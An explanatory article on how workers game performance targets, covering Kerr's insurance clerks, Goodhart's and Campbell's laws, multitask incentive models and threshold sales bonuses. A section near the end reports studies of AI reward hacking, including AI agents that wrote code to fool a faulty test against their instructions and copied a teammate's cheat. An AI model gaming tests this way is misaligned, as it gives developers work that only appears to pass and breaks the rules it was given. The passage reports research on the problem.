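# Gaming of fixed performance incentives: how rewards for reaching a target can displace the performance the target was meant to measure

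## What does it mean to game a performance target?

Gaming a performance target means improving the measured number in ways that follow the employer's rules but bring the employer no closer to what it wanted. Employers rely on such numbers because much of what they want is hard to observe. A manager cannot easily see whether a clerk settles claims correctly, or a head teacher whether pupils understand fractions. So they pick a number that usually tracks what they want and tie pay, promotion or blame to it. People then try to improve the number, often but not always by doing the job better.

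The management scholar Steven Kerr's *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995) describes a claims office at a large American insurance company that illustrates the four parts of a fixed performance incentive. The company gave each clerk a yearly raise of 3, 4 or 5 per cent, and nearly everyone got 4. But a clerk who was absent or late three times in any six months lost the whole raise. The *goal*, which is what the employer wants and usually cannot measure in full, was good work on claims. The *measure*, which the company recorded to stand in for the goal, was the number of absences and late arrivals. The *target* was a level of that measure, no more than two in six months, and the *reward* for meeting it was the raise.

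A clerk under that rule could really improve. One who used to skip the occasional Monday might come in and process claims, which improves both attendance and the work the employer wants done. Another might come in every day but stop worrying about whether the payments are right. This second clerk is neglecting what the employer does not measure, which economists attribute to how people divide limited effort between tasks that are rewarded and tasks that are not. Kerr thought such neglect was common in this office because hard work could earn at most one extra percentage point.

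Staff also gamed the scheme. The company counted occasions of absence, not days, so a ten-day absence counted the same as a two-day one. A clerk who feared a third absence could stay off sick during the second until the first was more than six months old. The clerk's record then looked better because the clerk had stayed at home longer. Staff with 20 or more years' service lost little money by doing this, as the company paid them tax-free sickness benefits of 90 per cent of salary.

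Gaming differs from falsification, in which the recorded value is untrue. A supervisor who marked a late clerk as punctual would be falsifying the record, though Kerr reports no such case. The two can look identical in a monthly summary, but an auditor who compares the records with the facts will catch only falsification, because the records are accurate in gaming.

The company also tracked the same office's accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Patients complained loudly when they were underpaid but tended to keep quiet when they were overpaid. When a doctor's statement left it unclear which of two operations had taken place, writing back to ask would have hurt another measure, the share of claims paid within two days. New clerks soon learned the local rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!" What lowers complaints differs from what makes payments correct, and this kind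 of mismatch between what improves a measure and what advances the goal is called *distortion*. Some of these clerks may have thought they were simply doing the job as colleagues had taught them, but they were still gaming the measure, because the definition depends on what an action does, whatever the motive.

### Two borderline cases

Suppose a mathematics teacher knows that the state test always includes fractions and hardly ever geometry, and so spends the spring on fractions. If the pupils come to understand fractions, they have learned something the school wanted them to learn, but the teacher has neglected geometry. Suppose instead the teacher notices that the test always shows fractions as slices of a pie, and drills the pupils on that picture. Scores rise, but the pupils are confused by fractions on a number line, so this is gaming. A practical way to tell the two cases apart is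 to give the pupils a different test on the same topic and see whether they still do better.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell described an experiment in Texarkana in which a school system paid outside contractors according to how much each pupil's test scores rose. The contractors taught pupils the answers to items on the final test, and defended this by arguing that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Most people thought it scandalous. A target can be gamed only if the goal is separate from the measure, so a buyer who wanted nothing but the score would have had no complaint. Hardly any school wants only that, but contracts often specify the measure without stating the goal. A dispute over whether someone gamed a target can therefore be a dispute over what the goal was. Campbell added that people still disagreed about milder practices, such as tutoring pupils on similar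 items from other tests.

The other case is a salesperson who is one contract short for March. A customer who has already decided to buy plans to sign on 3 April, but the salesperson asks them to sign on 27 March, and they don't mind. The sale is genuine and the date on the contract is true, but the sale has only moved from April to March. If the firm's goal is sales over the year, the request helped only the March figure, so it counts as gaming, though of about the mildest kind. Small changes in the facts would change this judgment. If the firm had badly needed cash in March, it would have wanted the salesperson to ask. A salesperson who offers a discount for the early signature has spent the firm's money just to change the date. One who lets the customer sign in April and writes "March" on the form has falsified the record.

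Some gaming does the employer almost no harm, and some of it hurts patients or pupils. Evidence that people game a target therefore does not by itself show how much harm the gaming does.

### Goodhart, Campbell, Strathern and Kerr

Four authors usually share the credit for the general idea, and they were not all making the same claim.

The British economist Charles Goodhart described the origin of his law in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. Each country chose the monetary aggregate (a total of cash and deposits) that had shown the steadiest relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that countries had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year Goodhart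 remarked that a regularity found in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He later called this a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The remark is about a statistical relationship that fails when a government tries to use it to control the economy, not about employees who cheat. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stressed that such relationships are genuine but depend heavily on the institutions of the period the data cover. Suppose a central bank restrains the growth of one type of deposit because spending has always risen and fallen with it. Savers move their money into a close substitute that the statistic leaves out, and spending continues as before, so the old relationship breaks down without anyone lying or shirking.

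Goodhart thought his law had the same core idea as the Lucas critique, the argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy are misleading under the new one. He considered his law rather more general because it also covers the people who set the target. They like to announce success, and may ignore it when they notice others manipulating the result.

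Campbell's law holds that the more heavily officials rely on a public statistic to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity they wanted to monitor. Campbell's police example shows both effects. Some American forces came under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could falsify the rate by not recording complaints, or by recording them only after solving the crime. The pressure could also distort justice itself, because officers could offer a burglar a lighter sentence in return for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal. He came closest to a comparison with Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though voting had elaborate precautions and the census had few. He attributed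 this to the fact that votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while until recently the census had decided very little.

Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once it becomes a target. Her sentence comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the audit of British universities, not pay schemes. Strathern was building on Keith Hoskin, who had already applied Goodhart's remark to accountability in general. One of her examples was the upper-second-class degree. The more universities come to expect that result of every student, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student. The degree would become less informative even if every student had earned it honestly.

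Strathern's wording is also much stronger than Goodhart's or Campbell's. Goodhart described a tendency and Campbell a matter of degree, but Strathern's sentence is unqualified. Taken literally, it means that no target can keep tracking its goal, an empirical claim that needs its own evidence. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, observed that readers have stretched Goodhart's phrase, perhaps so far that its meaning has become unclear, and that Campbell arguably has the better claim to having made the point first.

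Kerr's paper, first published in 1975, is the one that deals directly with workplaces. He argued that people who set rewards often reward behaviour they are trying to discourage and fail to reward the behaviour they want. This is broader than gaming, because some of his cases involve no stand-in measure. In Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists received $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for finding the same person competent. Of 598 proceedings completed in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. This figure cannot show how the fees affected the verdicts, since families and officials may bring mostly clear cases to court.

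Kerr offered several causes. Managers are drawn to simple, countable standards, which he thought could succeed in highly predictable work but would probably displace the goal elsewhere. They reward visible work, such as a professor's publications, over work that is harder to see, such as good teaching. Concern for fairness can rule out the more efficient reward. Sometimes the rewarder is a hypocrite who wants the behaviour he says he regrets.

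Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, were less critical of the organisations that Kerr had faulted. They argued that many organisations have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward that looks foolish given one goal may support the other. A police department, for example, may need its officers to do a lot of what is effectively social work. Where an organisation's goals really do conflict, this argument is a good reason to be slower to call something gaming. It does little to defend the claims office, because it is hard to think of any goal of an insurer that overpaying doubtful claims would serve.

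### Two meanings of "static"

Many of the schemes that people game are *static*, which can mean that the reward is the same for every case, easy or hard. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) uses the word this way in describing an experiment where people identified distorted images with help from an AI system. One group could earn a *static bonus*, an extra payment, the same for every image, for answering correctly without accepting the AI's suggestion. Another group could earn a *dynamic bonus*, paid for the same kind of answer but only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

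"Static" can also mean that the rule stays the same over time, however people respond to it. *When Less Is More* (2026) uses the word this way, contrasting static models with dynamic ones, in which a firm learns how workers game a measure and then revises it. The paper studies a company with a target of 200 AI queries a month. Under that target, 31 per cent of queries were repeats, personal or off-task.

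A scheme can be static over time but vary across cases, or the reverse. The dynamic bonus in the image experiment varied from picture to picture, but its rule stayed the same for the whole session, so a participant who found a way to exploit it could have kept doing so. Conversely, a sales quota can be the same for everyone even though managers rewrite it each quarter. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because varying a reward across cases can direct effort to where it is most useful, while revising the rule over time can close a loophole that workers have found.

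### Following and overriding AI advice

Employers can also reward people for how they treat *AI advice*, a recommendation from an AI system to a person who makes the final decision. *Reliance* means acting on that advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude. A person may distrust a system and still have to use it. *Overreliance* is following AI advice when one's own judgment would have been more accurate, and *underreliance* is rejecting AI advice when it would have been more accurate than one's own judgment.

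Many researchers use a simpler rule that counts accepting wrong advice as overreliance and rejecting right advice as underreliance. Ten of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed took this approach. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that it can lead to contradictions. Suppose an AI system is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a person is right in 60 and cannot tell which of the system's answers are wrong. The person's best policy is to follow the advice every time. The simpler rule would label all ten resulting errors overreliance, although any overriding would probably have made the results worse. Guo and colleagues instead measure how often the person sides with the system when the two disagree, and compare this with how often a rational decision-maker with the same information would do so. Siding with the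 system more often than that is overreliance, and doing so less often is underreliance. They separately count the loss from following the advice on the wrong cases, which can occur even when the overall frequency is right.

An employer can log every acceptance and override, but not how accurate the worker's own judgment would have been in the cases where the worker simply accepted the advice. Like the insurer's count of absences, the rate of acceptance or overriding is therefore a measure that a worker can raise or lower without making better decisions.

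## Why does paying for a measure pull effort away from the goal?

An employer who pays for claims closed, or for AI suggestions overridden, encourages people to work harder and also directs their effort towards what it counts. The standard economic model of pay in the 1970s and 1980s covered only the first effect. In that model, a worker supplies one kind of effort, output is effort plus luck, and pay is a salary plus a share of output. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives the best share as 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where r is how much the worker dislikes risk, σ² is how much luck varies, and c″ is how quickly extra effort becomes harder to bear. A worker who did not mind risk would keep every extra dollar of output. But "output" in this model means everything the employer cares about apart from wages, so a worker cannot raise it without serving the employer's goal. Gibbons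 admitted to "continuing embarrassment" that the model could not even express the title of Kerr's paper, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B".

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. They began with the dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favor of the narrow skills on the test. Both sides could be right in this model, now called the *multitask model*, because when one task earns a bonus, a worker who spends time on any other task gives up a chance to earn more of it.

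### A bonus on a flawed measure

Suppose an online shop employs someone to answer customers' questions. The worker can answer questions (call the amount e1) or improve the help pages so that fewer customers need to write in (e2). The worker can also split one customer's question into several tickets (g), which the rules allow but helps nobody. The shop values answers and better help pages equally, so its goal is e1 + e2. It can only count closed tickets, so its measure is e1 + g.

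Each activity has an *effort cost*, the money value of the time and attention it takes from the worker. Let x units of any activity cost x²/2. At level x, a little more work then costs x per unit. This extra cost is near zero at first and rises in proportion to the amount already done.

The shop pays a salary plus a bonus of b for each ticket. The worker answers questions until the effort cost of one more answer equals the bonus, which happens at e1 = b. The same reasoning gives g = b for splitting tickets. Work on the help pages pays nothing, so e2 = 0. The shop therefore gets b units of what it wanted. The worker's effort cost is b²/2 for answering and b²/2 for splitting, or b² in all. The surplus, meaning the goal minus the effort cost, is b − b².

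| Bonus per ticket (b) | Measure: tickets closed (2b) | Goal achieved (b) | Effort cost (b²) | Surplus (b − b²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.56 | −0.31 |

The surplus peaks at 0.25, when the bonus is 0.5, and has fallen to zero by the time the bonus reaches 1. The ticket count and the goal both keep rising down the table, so a manager who watched only the work coming out would see nothing wrong with a bonus of 1. The loss is in the wage bill, because salary and bonus together have to compensate the worker for all effort, including ticket splitting, or the worker will take another job. The bonus does not appear in the surplus because it only moves money from the shop to the worker, and the shop can offset it with a lower salary.

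If the two could agree on the work and trust each other to do it, the worker would put one unit into answers, one into help pages and none into splitting. The goal would come to 2, the effort cost to 1 and the surplus to 1. The best bonus on tickets therefore yields a quarter of the surplus that full cooperation would give.

Two faults in the measure account for the missing three quarters. It counts ticket-splitting, which is gaming, and it leaves out help-page work. If the shop could stop all ticket-splitting, the measure would be e1 alone, the best bonus would rise to 1, and the surplus would be 0.5. If it left the splitting alone but could count help-page work as well, the best bonus and the surplus would both be two thirds. In this example, the shop would gain more from counting help-page work than from stopping ticket-splitting.

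The calculation also assumes that the shop's manager knows about ticket-splitting. A manager who didn't would believe that the measure was e1, set the bonus at 1, and expect a surplus of 0.5, but the actual surplus would be zero.

### Distortion as an angle

The economist George Baker (2002) measured distortion as an angle, and Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006) adopted this method for their own model in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*. The method lists how much one unit of each activity adds to the goal and how much it adds to the measure. For answers, help pages and splitting, the list is (1, 1, 0) for the goal and (1, 0, 1) for the measure. Each list describes an arrow in space, and the distortion is the angle between the two arrows. An angle of zero means that the measure rewards activities in exactly the proportions the employer wants, while an angle of 90 degrees means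 that paying for the measure does nothing for the goal.

Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 1. Dividing that by the product of the two arrows' lengths, which are both √2, gives ½, the cosine of a 60-degree angle. In Gibbons's version of the model, the best bonus is this cosine times the length of the goal's arrow divided by the length of the measure's arrow. Here that is ½ × 1, the same 0.5 as in the table. The lengths only adjust for units. If the shop's software counted every ticket ten times, the best bonus per recorded ticket would be a tenth as large and nothing else would change. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, showed that the square of the cosine is the share of the full-cooperation surplus that the best bonus recovers when the worker does not mind risk. Here that share is a quarter, which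 is what the shop got.

Employers often choose a measure because it has moved with the goal in the past, but Gibbons, following Baker, argued that this is the wrong test. A division's accounting earnings and its firm's share price may move together because the business cycle drives both, but a manager paid on earnings still has reason to ignore the long-term work that the share price reflects. Past data can mislead even when luck doesn't affect the results. Suppose that before the shop introduced its bonus, workers answered questions out of habit and nobody split tickets. Closed tickets would then have matched answered questions one for one, whereas under the bonus, half the tickets come from splitting. Kaarbøe and Olsen credit Baker with the same explanation of why test scores that are highly informative about a school's pupils may lose that value once the school pays teachers based on them.

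The angle compares the measure with the goal, but the employer cares about how the worker's actual effort compares with the ideal effort. Budde pointed out that the two comparisons agree only if the tasks are independent and equally hard. In his example, the goal depends on one activity and the measure counts two, so the angle is 45 degrees, which implies that the bonus recovers half the surplus. But if doing either activity makes the other easier, an ideal worker would do some of both, and the bonus recovers three quarters of the surplus.

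In 1992, Baker studied a version in which the payment distorts effort across cases rather than across tasks. For example, a heating engineer might earn a fixed sum for every part fitted. In some homes the new part prevents a breakdown, and in others the old one would have lasted for years. The engineer can tell which homes are which but the firm cannot, so it pays the same for both. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that this is their own model in another form, with fitting needed parts and fitting unneeded parts as two tasks that the employer cannot tell apart. The same description applies to any reward that is static, meaning equal for every case, including one for overriding an AI system.

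### When tasks compete for the same hours

In the shop, the worker would have ignored the help pages with or without a bonus, so splitting tickets took no effort away from them. Gibbons acknowledged that his simple cost formula leaves out the possibly important case where tasks compete for a person's attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom built most of their argument on that case, which leads to a much harsher conclusion about bonuses.

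Suppose a worker divides an eight-hour day between two tasks, spending e1 hours on the first and e2 on the second, and produces √(e1·e2) toward the employer's goal. Neither task is worth anything without some of the other. A worker on a plain salary who splits the day evenly produces √(4 × 4) = 4. If the employer can measure only e1 and pays a reward for each hour of it, the worker earns more by spending all eight hours on the first task, and produces √(8 × 0) = 0. A reward of one cent an hour has the same effect as one of ten dollars, so the employer in this example does best to offer no bonus.

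Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a general version of this for a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or good advice. If the job is worthless when the builder puts no effort into these, the best salary-plus-bonus contract pays a fixed price and nothing for punctuality. This holds even if the builder does not mind risk, so the result does not depend on risk aversion, the older explanation for weak bonuses.

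The proof needs a worker who will put in the hours unpaid. Most earlier models assumed that people do nothing without a reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed instead that people enjoy working up to some point, and that within this limit they do not mind how they divide their time, so they do what the employer prefers. This indifference is also why a one-cent bonus is enough to ruin the result, and it is hard to believe that real builders or teachers are so indifferent. Suppose instead that the worker with eight hours values each unit of the result at a dollar. A bonus of 50 cents an hour on e1 would then shift the split to about 5.8 hours and 2.2 hours, and the result would fall from 4 to about 3.6. A bonus of a dollar would bring it down to about 2.8. Without indifference, the result no longer collapses suddenly, but the bonus still does harm as long as the worker's total hours stay the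 same.

If the bonus also leads people to work more, the employer must weigh that gain against the harm. For a worker who does not mind risk and who still does some of both tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus simplifies to B1 − B2·d. Here B1 is the value to the employer of a little more of the measured task, B2 is the value of a little more of the unmeasured one, and d is how much of the unmeasured task the worker drops for each extra unit of the measured one. Suppose a teacher gives up half an hour of class discussion for every extra hour of test practice. If an hour of either is worth $40 to the school, the best bonus is $20 an hour. If an hour of discussion is worth $80 instead, the best bonus is zero, and if it is worth more than $80, the school would do better to penalise test practice. Where the tasks help each other, d is negative and the best bonus is larger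 than it would be for the measured task alone.

The two economists thought this could explain why contracts so rarely include incentive clauses. Homeowners seldom offer contractors a reward for finishing renovations on time, though delays are common and unpleasant. Buyers of commercial buildings often do, because commercial construction is more standardised and they can specify and check quality by other means. Fast-food chains follow a similar pattern. Firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. A franchisee kept at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically received no explicit incentive on sales or profit. The franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to look after it, which a salaried manager on a large sales bonus would lack.

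These patterns fit the model, but Holmstrom and Milgrom set out to explain the shortage of incentive clauses, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. They also mentioned a rival explanation for the renovation contracts: owners keep changing the design, and each change would cancel the deadline. Somewhat better evidence comes from Anderson and Schmittlein's study of electronic components firms, which used their own salaried sales staff in some districts and independent agents in others. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers found it to measure an individual's sales.

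### When a flawed measure is still worth paying on

The shop should pay a bonus and the employer in the eight-hour example should not, even though both measures leave out half the job. The shop's worker would otherwise do nothing, so there is no unpaid work to lose, whereas the worker in the eight-hour example was already dividing the day well. An employer deciding whether to reward a flawed measure therefore needs to know what people do when nobody pays them for it. That depends on the particular workforce and can't be worked out from a formula.

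Even a badly distorted measure justifies some bonus if people would do little without being paid for it and the tasks do not compete. In Gibbons's formula, the best bonus rate is above zero for any angle below 90 degrees, though it may be very small. Some jobs also come close to having a single task. Gibbons cites Lazear's research on a firm that fitted car windscreens and moved its staff from salaries to payment per windscreen. Output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new scheme attracted and kept faster fitters. Gibbons regards this as an exception, since few jobs are so narrow or easy to check.

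Firms seem to behave roughly as this reasoning suggests. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examined bonus contracts for managers at car dealerships, using data on how risky, distorted and open to manipulation each measure was. Firms appeared to choose the least flawed measure available for the main bonus, to set how much pay depended on it according to its quality, and to use other measures to make up for what it left out. This doesn't show that the firms chose well, but it does suggest that the choice is usually between flawed measures.

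Removing a bonus does not remove every incentive to game a measure. Kaarbøe and Olsen observed that a teacher with no bonus may still teach to the test, because good scores make the teacher look talented and can lead to a higher salary or a better class. They also showed that such career pressures can reverse the usual advice about bonuses. If hopes of promotion already push staff towards work that impresses observers but has little value to the employer, a larger bonus on a different flawed measure may be worthwhile because it draws some of their attention away from that work. In some of their cases, the employer is better off when the measure with the bonus is distorted.

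All of these results concern pay that rises by the same amount for each extra unit of the measure. Gibbons noted that a reward for reaching a target gives people further reasons to game it. The models also treat the worker's own interest in the job as fixed, so a bonus can outweigh that interest but never reduce it. And they assume the employer sees only the measure, though most managers can also observe the work directly.

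### Measures that fail with nobody gaming them

A measure can stop tracking its goal even if every employee is honest and none of them tries to raise the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen once someone relies on the measure to choose or act, and only one of the four requires a second person with different aims.

They named the simplest one *regressional*. Any imperfect measure is partly the goal and partly noise, so picking the highest scores selects partly for luck. A company that promotes its ten best sellers, for example, will promote some people who just had a good territory. If skill and luck vary equally and independently across the sales force, and both follow a bell curve, someone who sold 20 per cent more than average will typically be only 10 per cent above average in skill. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable with any inexact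 measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, and treats it as the easiest of the four to deal with, because a statistician can estimate the luck and discount it. These views are compatible, because the company can correct its expectations of the ten people but will still have promoted some of the wrong ones.

In the *extremal* variant, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails at extreme values. Call centres with shorter calls may generally have more capable staff, but the centre with the very shortest calls may have a faulty line that cuts customers off. This is harder to foresee because data from the ordinary range don't show what happens outside it.

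The *causal* variant arises when the employer acts on the measure and breaks its link with the goal. An insurer might notice that teams with tidy desks make fewer mistakes, and so hire a cleaner. The desks become tidy but the mistakes continue, because a manageable workload was behind both the tidiness and the accuracy. The insurer saw a real correlation but misunderstood its cause. Manheim and Garrabrant write that an employer can spoil a measure even when it understands the causes correctly. Their example is someone who uses a good model of wind speeds to site windmills, but builds so many that they slow the wind.

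Only the *adversarial* variant involves another person's aims, as when call handlers who want a bonus for short calls hang up on anyone with a complicated problem. This variant is gaming, and it is the one the multitask model describes. Manheim and Garrabrant also include people who are offered no reward but know which measure a decision-maker will use and act to benefit from it. The four variants often occur together. If a manager finds that short calls no longer go with satisfied customers, the cause may be luck, a faulty line, an earlier decision or staff who hang up, and the monthly figures will be much the same in each case. The manager needs evidence of what staff did to conclude that they are gaming.

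How badly a measure fails when it becomes a target also depends on the kind of errors it contains. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguished a weak form of the law, in which raising the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They proved that the outcome depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. When such gaps are relatively frequent, the highest scores are increasingly likely to be errors, and pursuing them can be counterproductive. Strathern's unqualified sentence about measures and targets is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it may be right about a particular measure.

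### AI systems trained on a fixed reward

Manheim and Garrabrant meant their scheme to cover machine learning as well, where developers train a system by adjusting it towards whatever earns a higher score. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied the multitask model to such systems. A system with limited computation, scored on only some of the qualities its developer cares about, will also give too little to the unscored ones if it behaves as if it were dividing its computation according to a mixture of the score and the developer's real wishes. If human raters cannot easily tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a wrong but pleasing one, the system will put too much into pleasing people. The wage side of the model does not apply, because an AI system has no salary that must make up for wasted effort, no other job to leave for and no human-like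 aversion to effort. Nothing in training therefore matches the shop's calculation that a bonus of 0.5 is best. Unlike employers, developers can often inspect the scoring program and work out before release which qualities it overvalues, but they still have to ask people how much each quality should count.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left out the adversarial variant because models were not yet powerful enough for it, but current models are. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by writing code to fool it. The instructions forbade this, so it was rule-breaking rather than gaming. Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Among agents who could see that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94 per cent cheated, against 4 per cent of those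 who saw only honest work. The agents' training was already finished and the experiment paid them nothing, so a bonus cannot explain the difference. They resemble the insurance clerks who learned from colleagues to pay out when in doubt. The effect was far from universal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and when networks of 256 agents moved on to a second problem, none of the agents cheated.

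## What changes when the reward depends on reaching a fixed threshold?

The online shop's bonus rose by the same amount with every closed ticket. A *threshold reward* instead pays in full once the measure reaches a set level and pays nothing below it. One more sale is therefore worth a lot to someone close to that level, but almost nothing to someone far below it or safely past it.

Suppose a salesperson earns a $1,000 bonus for making at least 100 sales in a quarter. Effort and territory determine their expected sales, m. Luck makes actual sales vary around m in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of quarters end within 10 sales of m. The chance of making the bonus is Φ((m − 100)/10), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and the expected bonus is $1,000 times that chance.

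The expected bonus rises with m at a rate of 1,000 × φ((m − 100)/10) ÷ 10 dollars per sale, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. That height is 0.399 in the middle and 0.054 two standard deviations out, so one more expected sale is worth about $40 to someone who expects 100 sales and about $5 to someone who expects 80 or 120.

| Expected sales without extra effort | Chance of the bonus | Value of one more expected sale | Extra sales the person chooses to add |
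|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2% | $5 | 2.0 |
| 90 | 16% | $24 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 50% | $40 | 7.5 |
| 110 | 84% | $24 | 3.8 |
| 120 | 98% | $5 | 1.1 |

The last column is calculated in the same way as the online shop example, with an effort cost of 2x² dollars for x extra expected sales, or about $4x for the next one. The person at 90 adds the most, because each extra expected sale towards the target makes the next one more valuable. Under a steady rate of $10 a sale, which also pays $1,000 for 100 sales, all five people would add 2.5 expected sales.

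These five people make about 24 extra sales under the threshold, compared with 12.5 under the steady rate. But the extra sales are unevenly divided among them, and the total effort cost is about $350. If they had shared the extra sales equally, it would have been about $240.

### Giving up, pushing and saving sales for later

These differences grow as the deadline approaches, because there is less time for luck to change the total. If luck in one week is independent of luck in the next, the standard deviation of the remaining sales falls to 5 with a quarter of the period left. A further sale is then worth about $80 to someone on course for exactly 100, and less than three cents to someone on course for 80 or 120.

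Steenburgh (2008) derived the same pattern from a smaller case in *Effort or timing*. A salesperson can make at most one sale a month and earns a bonus for making two in a quarter. By the third month, someone who has sold nothing can no longer reach two, and someone who has already sold two has nothing left to earn, so both stop working. Only a salesperson with exactly one sale still has a reason to work, and she works harder than she did in the second month.

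People can also respond by moving sales between periods, without changing how hard they work or bringing the firm any extra customers. A salesperson with 97 sales on the last day of the quarter, and three customers who plan to sign next week, gains $1,000 by persuading them to sign today. Someone with 104 sales, or with 70, gains no bonus from another sale this quarter. If that person would otherwise expect 100 sales next quarter, holding back five orders until next week raises the chance of the next bonus from 50 to 69 per cent, which is worth about $190.

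### Extra work or moved sales?

A rise in sales before a deadline could come from harder work, from salespeople changing the timing of orders, or from customers who prefer to buy at that time of year. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal year ends and nonlinear incentive contracts*, accounted for seasonal buying by using differences in when firms' financial years end. If customers buy more computers in December, sales should also rise then for a manufacturer whose financial year ends in June. Any further rise that coincides with each firm's own year-end needs another explanation.

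Oyer found such a rise among American manufacturers between 1985 and 1992. Sales were higher at the end of the financial year than in the middle, and lower at the beginning. In the estimates Steenburgh reproduces for a few industries, computer sales rose by 5.3 per cent before the year-end and fell by 6.4 per cent after it, while sales of office machines rose by 4.3 per cent and fell by 4.4 per cent. The pattern seems to have lasted, since INSEAD Knowledge reports higher fourth-quarter sales among US public companies from 1989 to 2023.

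A rise and a fall of about the same size could mean that salespeople moved orders from one year into the other, or that they worked hard and then rested. Oyer allowed for both explanations. An earlier version of the paper, *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality* (Oyer, 1995), reported that average prices fell towards the year-end in many industries, though not by enough to account for the whole rise in revenue. The effects also varied with the type of product, the way firms distributed it and how often salespeople changed jobs. Oyer thought this fitted a model in which all salespeople can vary their effort but only some can influence when a customer buys.

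An order that moves by a few weeks costs the firm little beyond any discount and any bonus it triggers, so the percentages do not measure the firm's losses. Oyer did not see the pay contracts and assumed, reasonably, that bonus periods ended with the financial year. Firms also choose their year-ends, and one that closes its books just after its busy season would show a similar rise even if it paid no bonuses.

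Steenburgh had the pay contract and individual monthly sales for 2,570 salespeople at a large American maker of office equipment from 1999 to 2001. On top of a salary and commission, they could earn a bonus for meeting a quota in each of the first three quarters and a bigger one for meeting the full-year quota. Steenburgh looked at sales in the month after each deadline. After a good December, January sales should be poor if salespeople had pulled orders forward, but normal if they had only worked harder. To allow for customers' buying habits, he used the sales of independent dealers who sold the same firm's machines but had no quarter-end bonuses.

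Using averages for each sales force and allowing only for the year-end, Steenburgh got a result much like Oyer's, with January's fall larger than December's rise. But that calculation treated the busy months of March, June and September as ordinary ones. This overstated normal sales, so December's rise looked too small and January's fall too large. When he included the quarterly deadlines, January's fall came to 41 per cent of December's rise. In the individual records, it was about 10 per cent and not statistically distinguishable from zero. After allowing for customers' habits, he found that salespeople brought in an average of about $62,000 more in the last month of the year than in a normal month, when they brought in about $71,000. Nearly all of the increase seems to have come from extra work.

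The records only loosely fit the theory of giving up. People with no net sales for the year sold less than usual in December, but Steenburgh did not regard the drop as statistically significant. He also did not see coasting among people who had met their full-year quota. Their sales rose the most in December, which is not surprising because the contract paid a higher commission rate on everything above that quota.

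Steenburgh suspected that customers were the reason he found salespeople moving so few orders. The dealers' sales also rose at the end of each quarter and dropped afterwards, although their pay gave them no reason to time sales that way. Buyers may have had budgets to spend by a certain date, so a salesperson who asked them to wait would have lost the order. This evidence comes from one firm and doesn't overturn Oyer's finding that sales follow the financial year, but it makes the near-equal rise and fall in company totals rather weak evidence of gaming.

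### What it costs to move a deal

Salespeople can more easily change when customers buy if they can offer a lower price. Large business software is a good place to look for this because deals are big, buyers negotiate, and commission rates rise steeply with a person's sales in the quarter. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2007) describes rates that start at 2 per cent for someone who sells $100,000 and reach 25 per cent at $8 million. A salesperson below any given step still earns something, so this is not strictly a threshold reward, but the steps create a similar reason to gather sales into one period.

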